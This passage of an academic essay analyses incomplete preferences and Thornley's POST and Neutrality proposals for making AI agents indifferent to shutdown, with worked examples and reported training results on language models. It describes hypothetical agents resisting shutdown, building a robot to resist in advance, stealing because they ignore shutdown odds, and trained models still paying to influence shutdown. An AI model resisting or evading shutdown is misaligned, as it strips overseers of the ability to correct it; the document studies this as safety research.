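| Accept both | (2, 2.5) | One third to two thirds | B between A+ and A |
| Accept only A+ for B | (2.5, 1.5) | Two thirds or more | B at the bottom |

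The cut-off points are the weights at which B ties with A+ and with A. Each plan fits one strict ranking of the three outcomes, but no single ranking permits all three plans, even if it allows ties. An agent that trades only B for A+ keeps A when it could have B, so A must rank at least as high as B. An agent that trades only A for B keeps B when it could have A+, so B must rank at least as high as A+. A ranking that permitted both plans would therefore put A at least as high as A+, but the agent prefers A+ to A.

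Petersen and Wentworth are therefore each partly right. No agent with complete preferences would find exactly the same set of plans permissible as the agent does, but whichever plan the agent follows, some agent with complete preferences would follow it too.

The agent can lose out if it uses its freedom separately in each branch. Suppose it tosses a fair coin of its own in each branch to decide whether to trade. It then follows each of the four plans with equal probability, which gives

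¼ × [(1.5, 2) + (1, 3) + (2.5, 1.5) + (2, 2.5)] = (1.75, 2.25)

Accepting both swaps scores a quarter of a point higher on each function. It also stochastically dominates the separate tosses, in the sense Francis and Gustafsson defend, because it replaces a one-in-four chance of A with the same chance of A+ and leaves the chance of B unchanged.

More generally, let the agent accept B for A with probability p and A+ for B with probability r. Its plan is then worth

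(1.5 − 0.5p + r, 2 + p − 0.5r)

If p and r are both below 1, raising them by the same amount improves both scores. The plan is therefore undominated only if p or r is 1, so the agent may randomise in one branch only if it always trades in the other.

This affects Petersen's claim that an agent doesn't mind how probability is spread among its permissible options. The claim is true of A+ and B but not of these three plans, although all three are permissible. If the agent chooses among them at random with equal chances, p and r are both two thirds, which is worth about (1.83, 2.33). The agent prefers accepting both swaps to that. So checking that each option is permissible isn't enough to ensure that an agent won't mind shifts in probability among them.

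### Tests that could reveal a gap

A later commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* asked for an example of behaviour that complete preferences could not represent. Petersen proposed comparing the agent's choices from two menus. Offered A, A+ and B, the agent will take A+ or B, as it might if it were indifferent between them. The second menu, A+, B and B+, tests whether a small improvement to B settles the choice. An agent indifferent between A+ and B would always take B+, but an agent with a preferential gap might still take A+.

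Two observations can therefore be enough to rule out a complete ranking that keeps B+ above B. If the agent takes B from the first menu and A+ from the second, the ranking would have to put B at least level with A+, and A+ at least level with B+, which is impossible if B+ is above B. The task is much harder for an experimenter who can't choose the menus. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (2025), Ribeiro and Daniel Cajueiro find that without completeness, testing whether choices fit a preference becomes computationally hard.

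Petersen also gave a version in which the agent makes two choices in a row and keeps both results. It first picks A or B+, and then A+ or B. If it doesn't care about the order in which it receives them, it rules out ending with A and B, because it prefers A+ and B+. The other three pairs are permissible. Petersen argued that treating the agent as indifferent between A and B+ would wrongly exclude ending with B+ and B. That is correct, but the agent still rules out A and B, the only pair that would have revealed the gap by itself, because ending with it requires choosing A over B+ and then B over A+.

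The weighted-sum result explains why this keeps happening. Suppose the agent knows the whole tree, averages over chance events and can randomise. If its overall plan is undominated, the plan is best under some single set of weights. The agent's choice at every point it has some chance of reaching must also be best under those weights, because otherwise it could raise the plan's weighted total by choosing differently there. An agent with complete preferences, choosing freely between ties, could therefore have made every choice that an observer sees this agent make. This largely answers Wentworth's question in his favour for agents of this kind.

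It also affects Petersen's test. Let B+ be (1.5, 3.5) as before, and suppose the agent adds up its scores over the two menus. Taking B and then A+ gives a total of (4, 5), while taking A+ and then B+ gives (4.5, 5.5). An agent that foresees both menus won't make the choices that would reveal its gap.

The agent may still take B and then A+ if the second menu is unlikely. Suppose that menu appears with probability q. If the agent compares only plans that don't randomise, taking B and then A+ is dominated only when q is two thirds or more. An agent that can randomise has a better plan for any positive q. It takes A+ instead of B from the first menu with probability q, and always takes B+ if the second menu appears. This gains q × (0.5, 0.5) over taking B and then A+.

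The test is more promising if the second menu comes as a surprise. If the agent doesn't know about that menu when it takes B, it hasn't turned down any plan that it knew to be better. Global-DSM then permits it to take A+ from the second menu, because it has a gap between A+ and B+. Those two choices would reveal the gap in a single run.

Running separate copies of the agent is less conclusive. If one copy takes B from the first menu and another takes A+ from the second, no single complete ranking fits both choices. But each copy might have drawn its own complete ranking at random when it started, which is close to how Wentworth describes an agent following DSM. A surprise menu can distinguish such copies from copies with a preferential gap, because a copy that had settled on a ranking would keep to it and a copy with a gap might not. Even then, a test can't rule out a gap, since the agent's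 preferences would permit the revealing choices without requiring them.

### Why not build the complete agent?

The same commenter agreed that incomplete preferences are useful for predicting what an agent will do, but saw no use for them in designing safer agents. The commenter argued that if an agent with complete preferences could have made any given decision, we should just build that agent.

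For one known tree, this is a good argument. A designer who is content with accepting both swaps in the two-branch tree can build an agent that maximises the equally weighted sum of the two functions. That agent will behave the same way without needing DSM or a memory of options it has passed up.

But the agent will use those weights in every other tree. Suppose it holds A+, and someone will replace A+ with B unless the agent pays a tenth of a point on each function. With equal weights, A+ is worth 2.5 and B is worth 2, so the agent has to pay. An agent with a gap compares (2.9, 1.9) with (1, 3) and may decline to pay. An agent with complete preferences could also decline if it ranked B above A+ or only slightly below it. But it would then have to pay to stop someone from replacing B with A, unless the fee was large enough. If the fee is small, no choice of weights gives an agent that will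 decline in both situations. Wentworth was asking for refusals like these, and the agent that the commenter proposes can't provide them.

The agent with gaps won't necessarily stand by. In either situation taken alone, DSM permits it to stand by or to pay. If it expects the two situations with equal probability, standing by in both leaves it with B half the time and A the other half, which is worth (1.5, 2). If the fee lowers each utility function by f, paying in both is worth (2 − f, 2.5 − f). An agent that averages each function over the two situations will rule out standing by in both whenever the fee is less than half a point. To get an agent that reliably stands by, a designer needs both gaps and a way of ranking lotteries that doesn't trade one situation off against the other.

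## How shutdown proposals rank lotteries over when an agent is shut down

An agent that blocks its shutdown button can rarely be sure that it will run longer as a result. Its operators may find another way to stop it, or may never have meant to press the button. Blocking the button therefore replaces one lottery over shutdown times with another. A designer who relies on preferential gaps needs to know how the agent will rank those lotteries.

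In 2023 and 2024, Thornley proposed two rules for ranking lotteries over when an agent is shut down, called Timestep Dominance and Timestep Near-Dominance. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) derives a similar rule from a few simpler conditions and extends it to rank almost every pair of lotteries the agent will face.

### Gaps between lives of different lengths

Thornley calls a possible life of the agent a trajectory, and measures its length by the number of timesteps before the agent shuts down. His design starts from a condition he calls POST, for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories:

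- the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length;
- it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and has no preference between them if it would choose at random.

These gaps are wider than John and David's. In theirs, a large enough improvement to A makes the agent prefer it to B, but no number of extra paperclips makes a POST agent prefer a long life to a short one. If the agent can compare all lives of the same length, each length forms one of Petersen's comparability classes.

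An agent choosing between certain early shutdown and certain late shutdown would choose at random, and so would sometimes resist shutdown. Thornley replies that competent agents never face this choice, because they give some probability to every length of time before shutdown, whatever they do. An agent that gave a length zero probability could never raise that probability by standard updating, whatever it observed. It might also accept a bet that would make it lose everything if that length came about and gain nothing otherwise. Thornley calls two lotteries "same-length" if they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths, even if one makes early shutdown 99 percent likely and the other 1 percent.

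Even if this means that every competent agent would choose only between same-length lotteries, the proposal is not trivial, because that claim concerns the agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. An ordinary agent can think both lengths possible and still prefer the longer one, which gives it a reason to make the longer one more likely.

### Why averaging doesn't settle the choice

In Thornley's main example, the agent cares only about paperclips and can allow shutdown or resist it. Resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip but makes it much more likely to run longer.

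| Action | If it shuts down early | If it shuts down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. An agent with POST's gaps that follows the set-of-utilities model might resist or allow it. To produce gaps that wide, its set must include one function that rates every long life at least as high as every short one, and another that does the reverse. If each function also counts paperclips equally within a length, resisting has higher expected utility under the first function and lower under the second. Stochastic dominance doesn't settle the choice, because with these gaps it only ranks lotteries that give each length the same probability.

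POST therefore isn't enough to keep the agent from resisting shutdown, even if the agent plans perfectly. Thornley needs a way of ranking lotteries that the set-of-utilities model doesn't provide.

### From POST to Neutrality

Thornley first extends the agent's preferential gaps from trajectories to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. If two lotteries have no trajectory lengths in common, the lack of preference between them follows from Lederman's Negative Dominance, because the agent has no preference between any possible trajectory of one and any possible trajectory of the other.

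Some pairs of lotteries have only some of their possible lengths of life in common. For these pairs, Thornley assumes that preferences never form a cycle and adds a condition called Non-Arbitrariness. Under this condition, an agent that ranks any such pair must also rank the pairs where a preference is most justified, which are those in which one lottery is very likely to turn out better and never turns out worse. In the table, each state has a probability of one third, and each entry gives the dollars earned and the length of the life.

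| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| Second | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| Third | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| Fourth | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| Fifth | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| Sixth | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each of the six options is better than the next in two of the three states, with a gap in the third, and the sixth is related to the first in the same way. If a two-thirds chance of a better result counts as very likely, Non-Arbitrariness leads to a cycle. Stricter thresholds need more states, but the argument is the same. The agent must therefore leave all such pairs unranked. Non-Arbitrariness seems the least plausible of these assumptions, because an agent could have a few preferences of this kind without having all of them. Thornley says designers could also train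 the agent directly to have preferences only between same-length lotteries.

Thornley's next condition, If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts (ILPACS), gives the agent a reason to allow shutdown. If an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose your flavour and you have no preference among the flavours, you wouldn't pay the server a dollar to make one more likely. Similarly, suppose an agent has no preference among the possible results of a lottery, and a second lottery makes at least one of those results worse and none better. ILPACS says the agent must prefer the first lottery, however the second changes the probabilities.

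ILPACS doesn't hold for every agent with gaps, though it sounds reasonable. Take three flavours worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two utility functions, with a gap between each pair. If a wheel gives the third flavour 80 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent, a spin is worth (0.42, 0.42) on average. Suppose the agent can give up 0.01 on each function to cut the chance of the third flavour to 2 percent and raise the others to 49 percent each. The spin is then worth (0.488, 0.488). An agent that compares lotteries by their average on each function prefers this trade, but ILPACS forbids it. Thornley needs ILPACS only for shifts between lives of different lengths, where POST's wider gaps rule out this counterexample. Even there, ILPACS adds preferences that averaging alone doesn't produce.

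Together, these conditions imply a rule that Thornley calls Neutrality. The agent compares two same-length lotteries one length at a time, and always chooses the first if it is at least as good given every length and better given at least one length. In unpublished work that Thornley describes, Petersen derives the same rule by comparing lotteries within each comparability class.

In the paperclip example, the agent allows shutdown because doing so gives one more paperclip than resisting, whether the agent shuts down early or late. Even if resisting used up only a hundredth of a paperclip, and so yielded 2.79 expected paperclips against 1.2 for allowing shutdown, the agent would still allow it. Thornley thinks resistance almost always uses some resources that the agent could have spent on its goals, so Neutrality rules it out in almost all situations. Neutrality also keeps the agent from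 spending resources to bring shutdown forward. Wentworth asked for an agent that refuses to do either, and an agent that averages over early and late shutdown might not refuse both.

### Adding up the lengths

Neutrality alone would leave the agent unable to make many useful choices. Suppose it can earn either one dollar now or three dollars later if it is still running. The first option is better if it shuts down early and the second is better if it shuts down late, so Neutrality doesn't rank them.

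Thornley extends the rule to cases like this and calls the result Neutrality+. For each length *l*, the agent has a utility function *u_l* over lotteries that are certain to have that length. Write *X_l* for what lottery X yields given that length. For two same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l)

The sums leave out the probability of each length, so allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. Investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, and taking the dollar now scores 1 + 1 = 2.

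To add up these scores, the agent must be able to compare a gain in a short life with a gain in a long one. Thornley adapts a method from Frank Ramsey that uses two lotteries. One gives an even chance of $1 in a short life or $0 in a long one, and the other gives an even chance of $0 in a short life or $1 in a long one. If the agent is indifferent between them, the extra dollar is worth the same in both lives. This doesn't require any preference between a short life and a long one, because both lotteries give each length the same chance.

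The proof also uses Transitivity and a weak form of Independence that covers only indifference between lotteries with the same chances of each length. For the investment example it goes as follows:

1. Consider a third lottery with an even chance of each length, worth $0 if the life is short and $2.50 if it is long. Investing is as good given a short life and better given a long one, so by Neutrality the agent prefers to invest.
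2. Move $1.20 from the long life to the short one, making them worth $1.30 and $1.20. By Ramsey's method, the agent is indifferent to this change.
3. The new lottery is better than taking the dollar now, whichever length comes about. By Neutrality, the agent prefers it.
4. By Transitivity, the agent prefers investing to taking the dollar now.

A designer can choose how to weigh gains in lives of different lengths against each other. If an extra dollar in a short life counts as much as an extra 50 cents in a long one, the agent acts as though the short life were half as likely as the long one, and as though it couldn't change those odds.

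### How complete the ranking is

The formula gives each same-length lottery a single total, so it leaves no gap between any two with different totals. If the agent never prefers one lottery to another with the same total, it is indifferent between them, since improving either one would make the agent prefer it. Thornley concludes that the agent's preferences over same-length lotteries are complete. Gaps remain between lives of different lengths, and between lotteries that don't share all their lengths. If competent agents face only same-length lotteries once deployed, these gaps will never affect their choices there. On this view the gaps matter mainly in training, where the agent learns from choices between lives of different lengths to ignore the probabilities of those lengths later.

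This makes the agent's behaviour predictable, but it doesn't fill the gaps in its preferences as a completion would. An agent whose completed preferences ranked long lives above short ones, and which averaged over chance events, would accept some loss to make a long life more likely. An agent that follows Neutrality+ never would if the loss made things worse within each length. The weighted-sum result, on which an undominated plan always fits some completion, also doesn't apply, because it assumes the agent averages over chance events.

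The ranking is also discontinuous. Suppose two options each have a one-in-a-million chance of a long life. The first gives $1 if the life is short and $100 if it is long. The second gives $10 if the life is short and nothing if it is long. With equal weights, the first option scores 101 and the second scores 10, so the agent chooses the first. If the chance of a long life fell to zero, it would choose the second. A designer could reduce the weight on long lives, but the same weights would then apply in situations where a long life was likely.

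A more complete ranking doesn't always favour shutdown either. Thornley describes a case in which successful resistance would show the agent that it is more powerful than it thought. Allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip in a short life and 3 in a long one, while resisting yields 0 and 10. Neutrality doesn't rank these options, but Neutrality+ makes the agent resist, because resisting yields a total of 10 paperclips across the two lives and allowing shutdown yields 4. Thornley replies that resisting with very few resources would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist feebly. In his version, this yields 0 and 11 paperclips and raises the chance of a long life only from 10 percent to 10.01 percent. That is plausible when more effort adds little evidence, but the ranking doesn't guarantee it.

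### Independence and commitments to resist

Neutrality and Neutrality+ satisfy Negative Dominance but not Independence, so Thornley's agent gives up the same axiom as Lederman's theory. Negative Dominance holds because the agent prefers one lottery to another only if the first is better given at least one length of life, which means some life in the first is better than some life of the same length in the second. Thornley shows that the agent violates Independence with an example in which it tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the agent can allow or resist shutdown. If it lands tails, the agent is certain to live a long life with one paperclip.

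| Lottery | Given a short life | Given a long life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (80% chance) | 6 (20% chance) | 7 |
| Resist | 1 (20% chance) | 5 (80% chance) | 6 |
| Toss, then allow on heads | 1 (40% chance) | 1.83 on average (60% chance) | 2.83 |
| Toss, then resist on heads | 1 (10% chance) | 2.78 on average (90% chance) | 3.78 |

Before the coin toss, the agent prefers a plan to resist shutdown if the coin lands heads, because resisting raises the chance that a long life is a good one rather than the result of tails. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent prefers to allow shutdown. This reversal makes Gustafsson's money pump for Independence applicable. If the agent foresees that it will allow shutdown after heads, it will give up as much as about 0.47 paperclips in each length to bind itself to resist, even though it could have resisted after heads without giving up any.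 Petersen's guarantees don't cover agents whose preferences reverse in this way.

Following earlier work on shutdown, Thornley calls this kind of behaviour managing the news. He imagines an agent that builds a robot in advance to resist shutdown if a coin lands heads. In his example, the robot raises the agent's total from 4.5 to about 5.33. The agent wouldn't build it if it cost a dollar in each length, but by the same formula it would if the cost were under about 42 cents. Thornley doesn't expect this to cause much trouble in practice:

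- binding oneself takes resources, and operators can make it more expensive;
- an agent that ignores its chance of shutdown will bind itself in the cheapest way, which will probably be easy for operators to notice;
- if the cheapest way happens to be hidden, the agent will probably commit to shutting down at once unless the news is extremely good, since that comes close to the best it can do given each length.

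These are guesses about what downsides commitments will have and which commitments the agent will choose. The last guess still allows the agent to resist shutdown when it gets extremely good news.

Thornley answers the money pump for Completeness by saying that the agent can keep its preferential gaps if it makes a plan and sticks to it. But an agent that sticks to its plans even against a later preference could plan to resist shutdown if the coin lands heads, and then do so without giving anything up to bind itself. To protect the gaps without this risk, a designer would want a rule like Petersen's DSM, which never overrides a current preference.

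### What it costs to ignore the probabilities

An agent that doesn't care how likely it is to be shut down will also take risks that its operators would rather it avoided. Thornley gives the example of an agent that can earn $1 by legal work or steal $2. If it is still running afterwards, it earns another $100. Stealing makes early shutdown 99 percent likely, and working makes it 1 percent likely. Working therefore yields $100 on average, and stealing yields $3. But the agent steals, because stealing yields a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early.

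Thornley accepts this as a drawback, but argues that operators can shut the agent down and retrain it. If training makes theft count for two dollars less, the agent works instead of stealing. Changing only the weights on the two lengths wouldn't help, because stealing scores higher at both.

David Thorstad makes a similar criticism in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He compares these agents to someone who argues that not paying their taxes will leave them richer whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley considers a similar analogy about paying to protect a car's windscreen. He replies that the car owner would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than keep the money and have a broken one, whereas his agent has no preference between a long life and a short one. This reply defends the agent's consistency, but it doesn't help a user who wanted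 the extra work.

Thorstad illustrates the loss with a small grid in which an agent collects coins. The game lasts two timesteps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary trained agent presses the button to collect more coins, while an agent trained towards POST's gaps chooses at random between the short game and the long one. Thorstad notes that designers can make the loss as large as they like by adding coins that the agent can reach only in the longer game. With two equally likely lengths, though, the agent still collects at least half of what the best policy would. The proportional loss is greater in the theft example, where the agent loses 97 percent of the expected money, and a larger later payment would push the loss closer to 100 percent.

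Thorstad thinks more evidence is needed that powerful agents would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, so giving up performance to prevent such resistance may be unnecessary. Thornley presents his proposal as a third line of defence, in case training fails to give an agent the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. How much performance is worth giving up therefore depends on how likely the other two defences are to fail.

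### Gaps in the user's preferences

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) use incomplete preferences differently. Their robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences but has to learn them from her choices. It can act at once, do nothing, or leave the decision to her, who may then switch it off. They prove that the robot always stays under her supervision if she is fully rational. If she sometimes makes mistakes, this is guaranteed only if the robot represents its own uncertainty about what she wants.

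In this model, the person is the one with incomplete preferences. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone forced to choose may choose differently on different occasions, and the robot will then treat her as less rational than she is, which weakens its reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want the robot to allow for gaps in her preferences, but its own preferences about when to shut down can be complete.

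One proposal gives the person's shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying it. Such an agent can have complete preferences and satisfy Independence, so it avoids the money pump to which Thornley's agent may be vulnerable. But if it ranks lotteries first by their chance of obeying the instruction, it will sacrifice any amount of useful work to raise that chance by one in a billion. A neutral agent won't give up anything to make shutdown more likely, which is the opposite problem.

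### What the training experiments test

Designers can train towards POST with a method called DReST, which gives an agent less reward when it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. The agent can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before, so it does best by choosing at random. Thornley et al. trained simple agents this way in gridworlds in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. The agents learned to vary the length of their trajectories and pursue their goals effectively within each length. These experiments test whether agents lack preferences between trajectories of different lengths, but not how they rank lotteries.

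Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to language models and added a test that comes closer. The models could pay a cost to influence when shutdown occurred, a kind of choice they had not met in training. Cullen and colleagues report results for two models:

| Measure | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 to 0.30 | 0.42 to 0.23 |
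| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 0.59 to 0.01 | 0.53 to 0.00 |

Another account of the work, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, covers four models. The share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than for the same models trained on a conventional reward. The difference was 17 to 27 points in a follow-up test where the expected gain from influencing shutdown was low.

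These results are encouraging, but Neutrality requires an agent never to sacrifice anything for such influence, and the two models still chose to do so with an average probability of 23 to 30 percent. Influencing shutdown was almost never their most likely choice, so they don't seem to have preferred it on some prompts and rejected it on others. By Thornley's behavioural definition, they mostly had no preference between making the sacrifice and not making it. An agent with POST's preference gaps would behave the same way if it averaged over chance events, but Neutrality requires a definite preference against the sacrifice. The test also doesn't show whether the models would add up gains across lengths, as Neutrality+ requires, or make a sacrifice in advance to bind themselves to resist shutdown.
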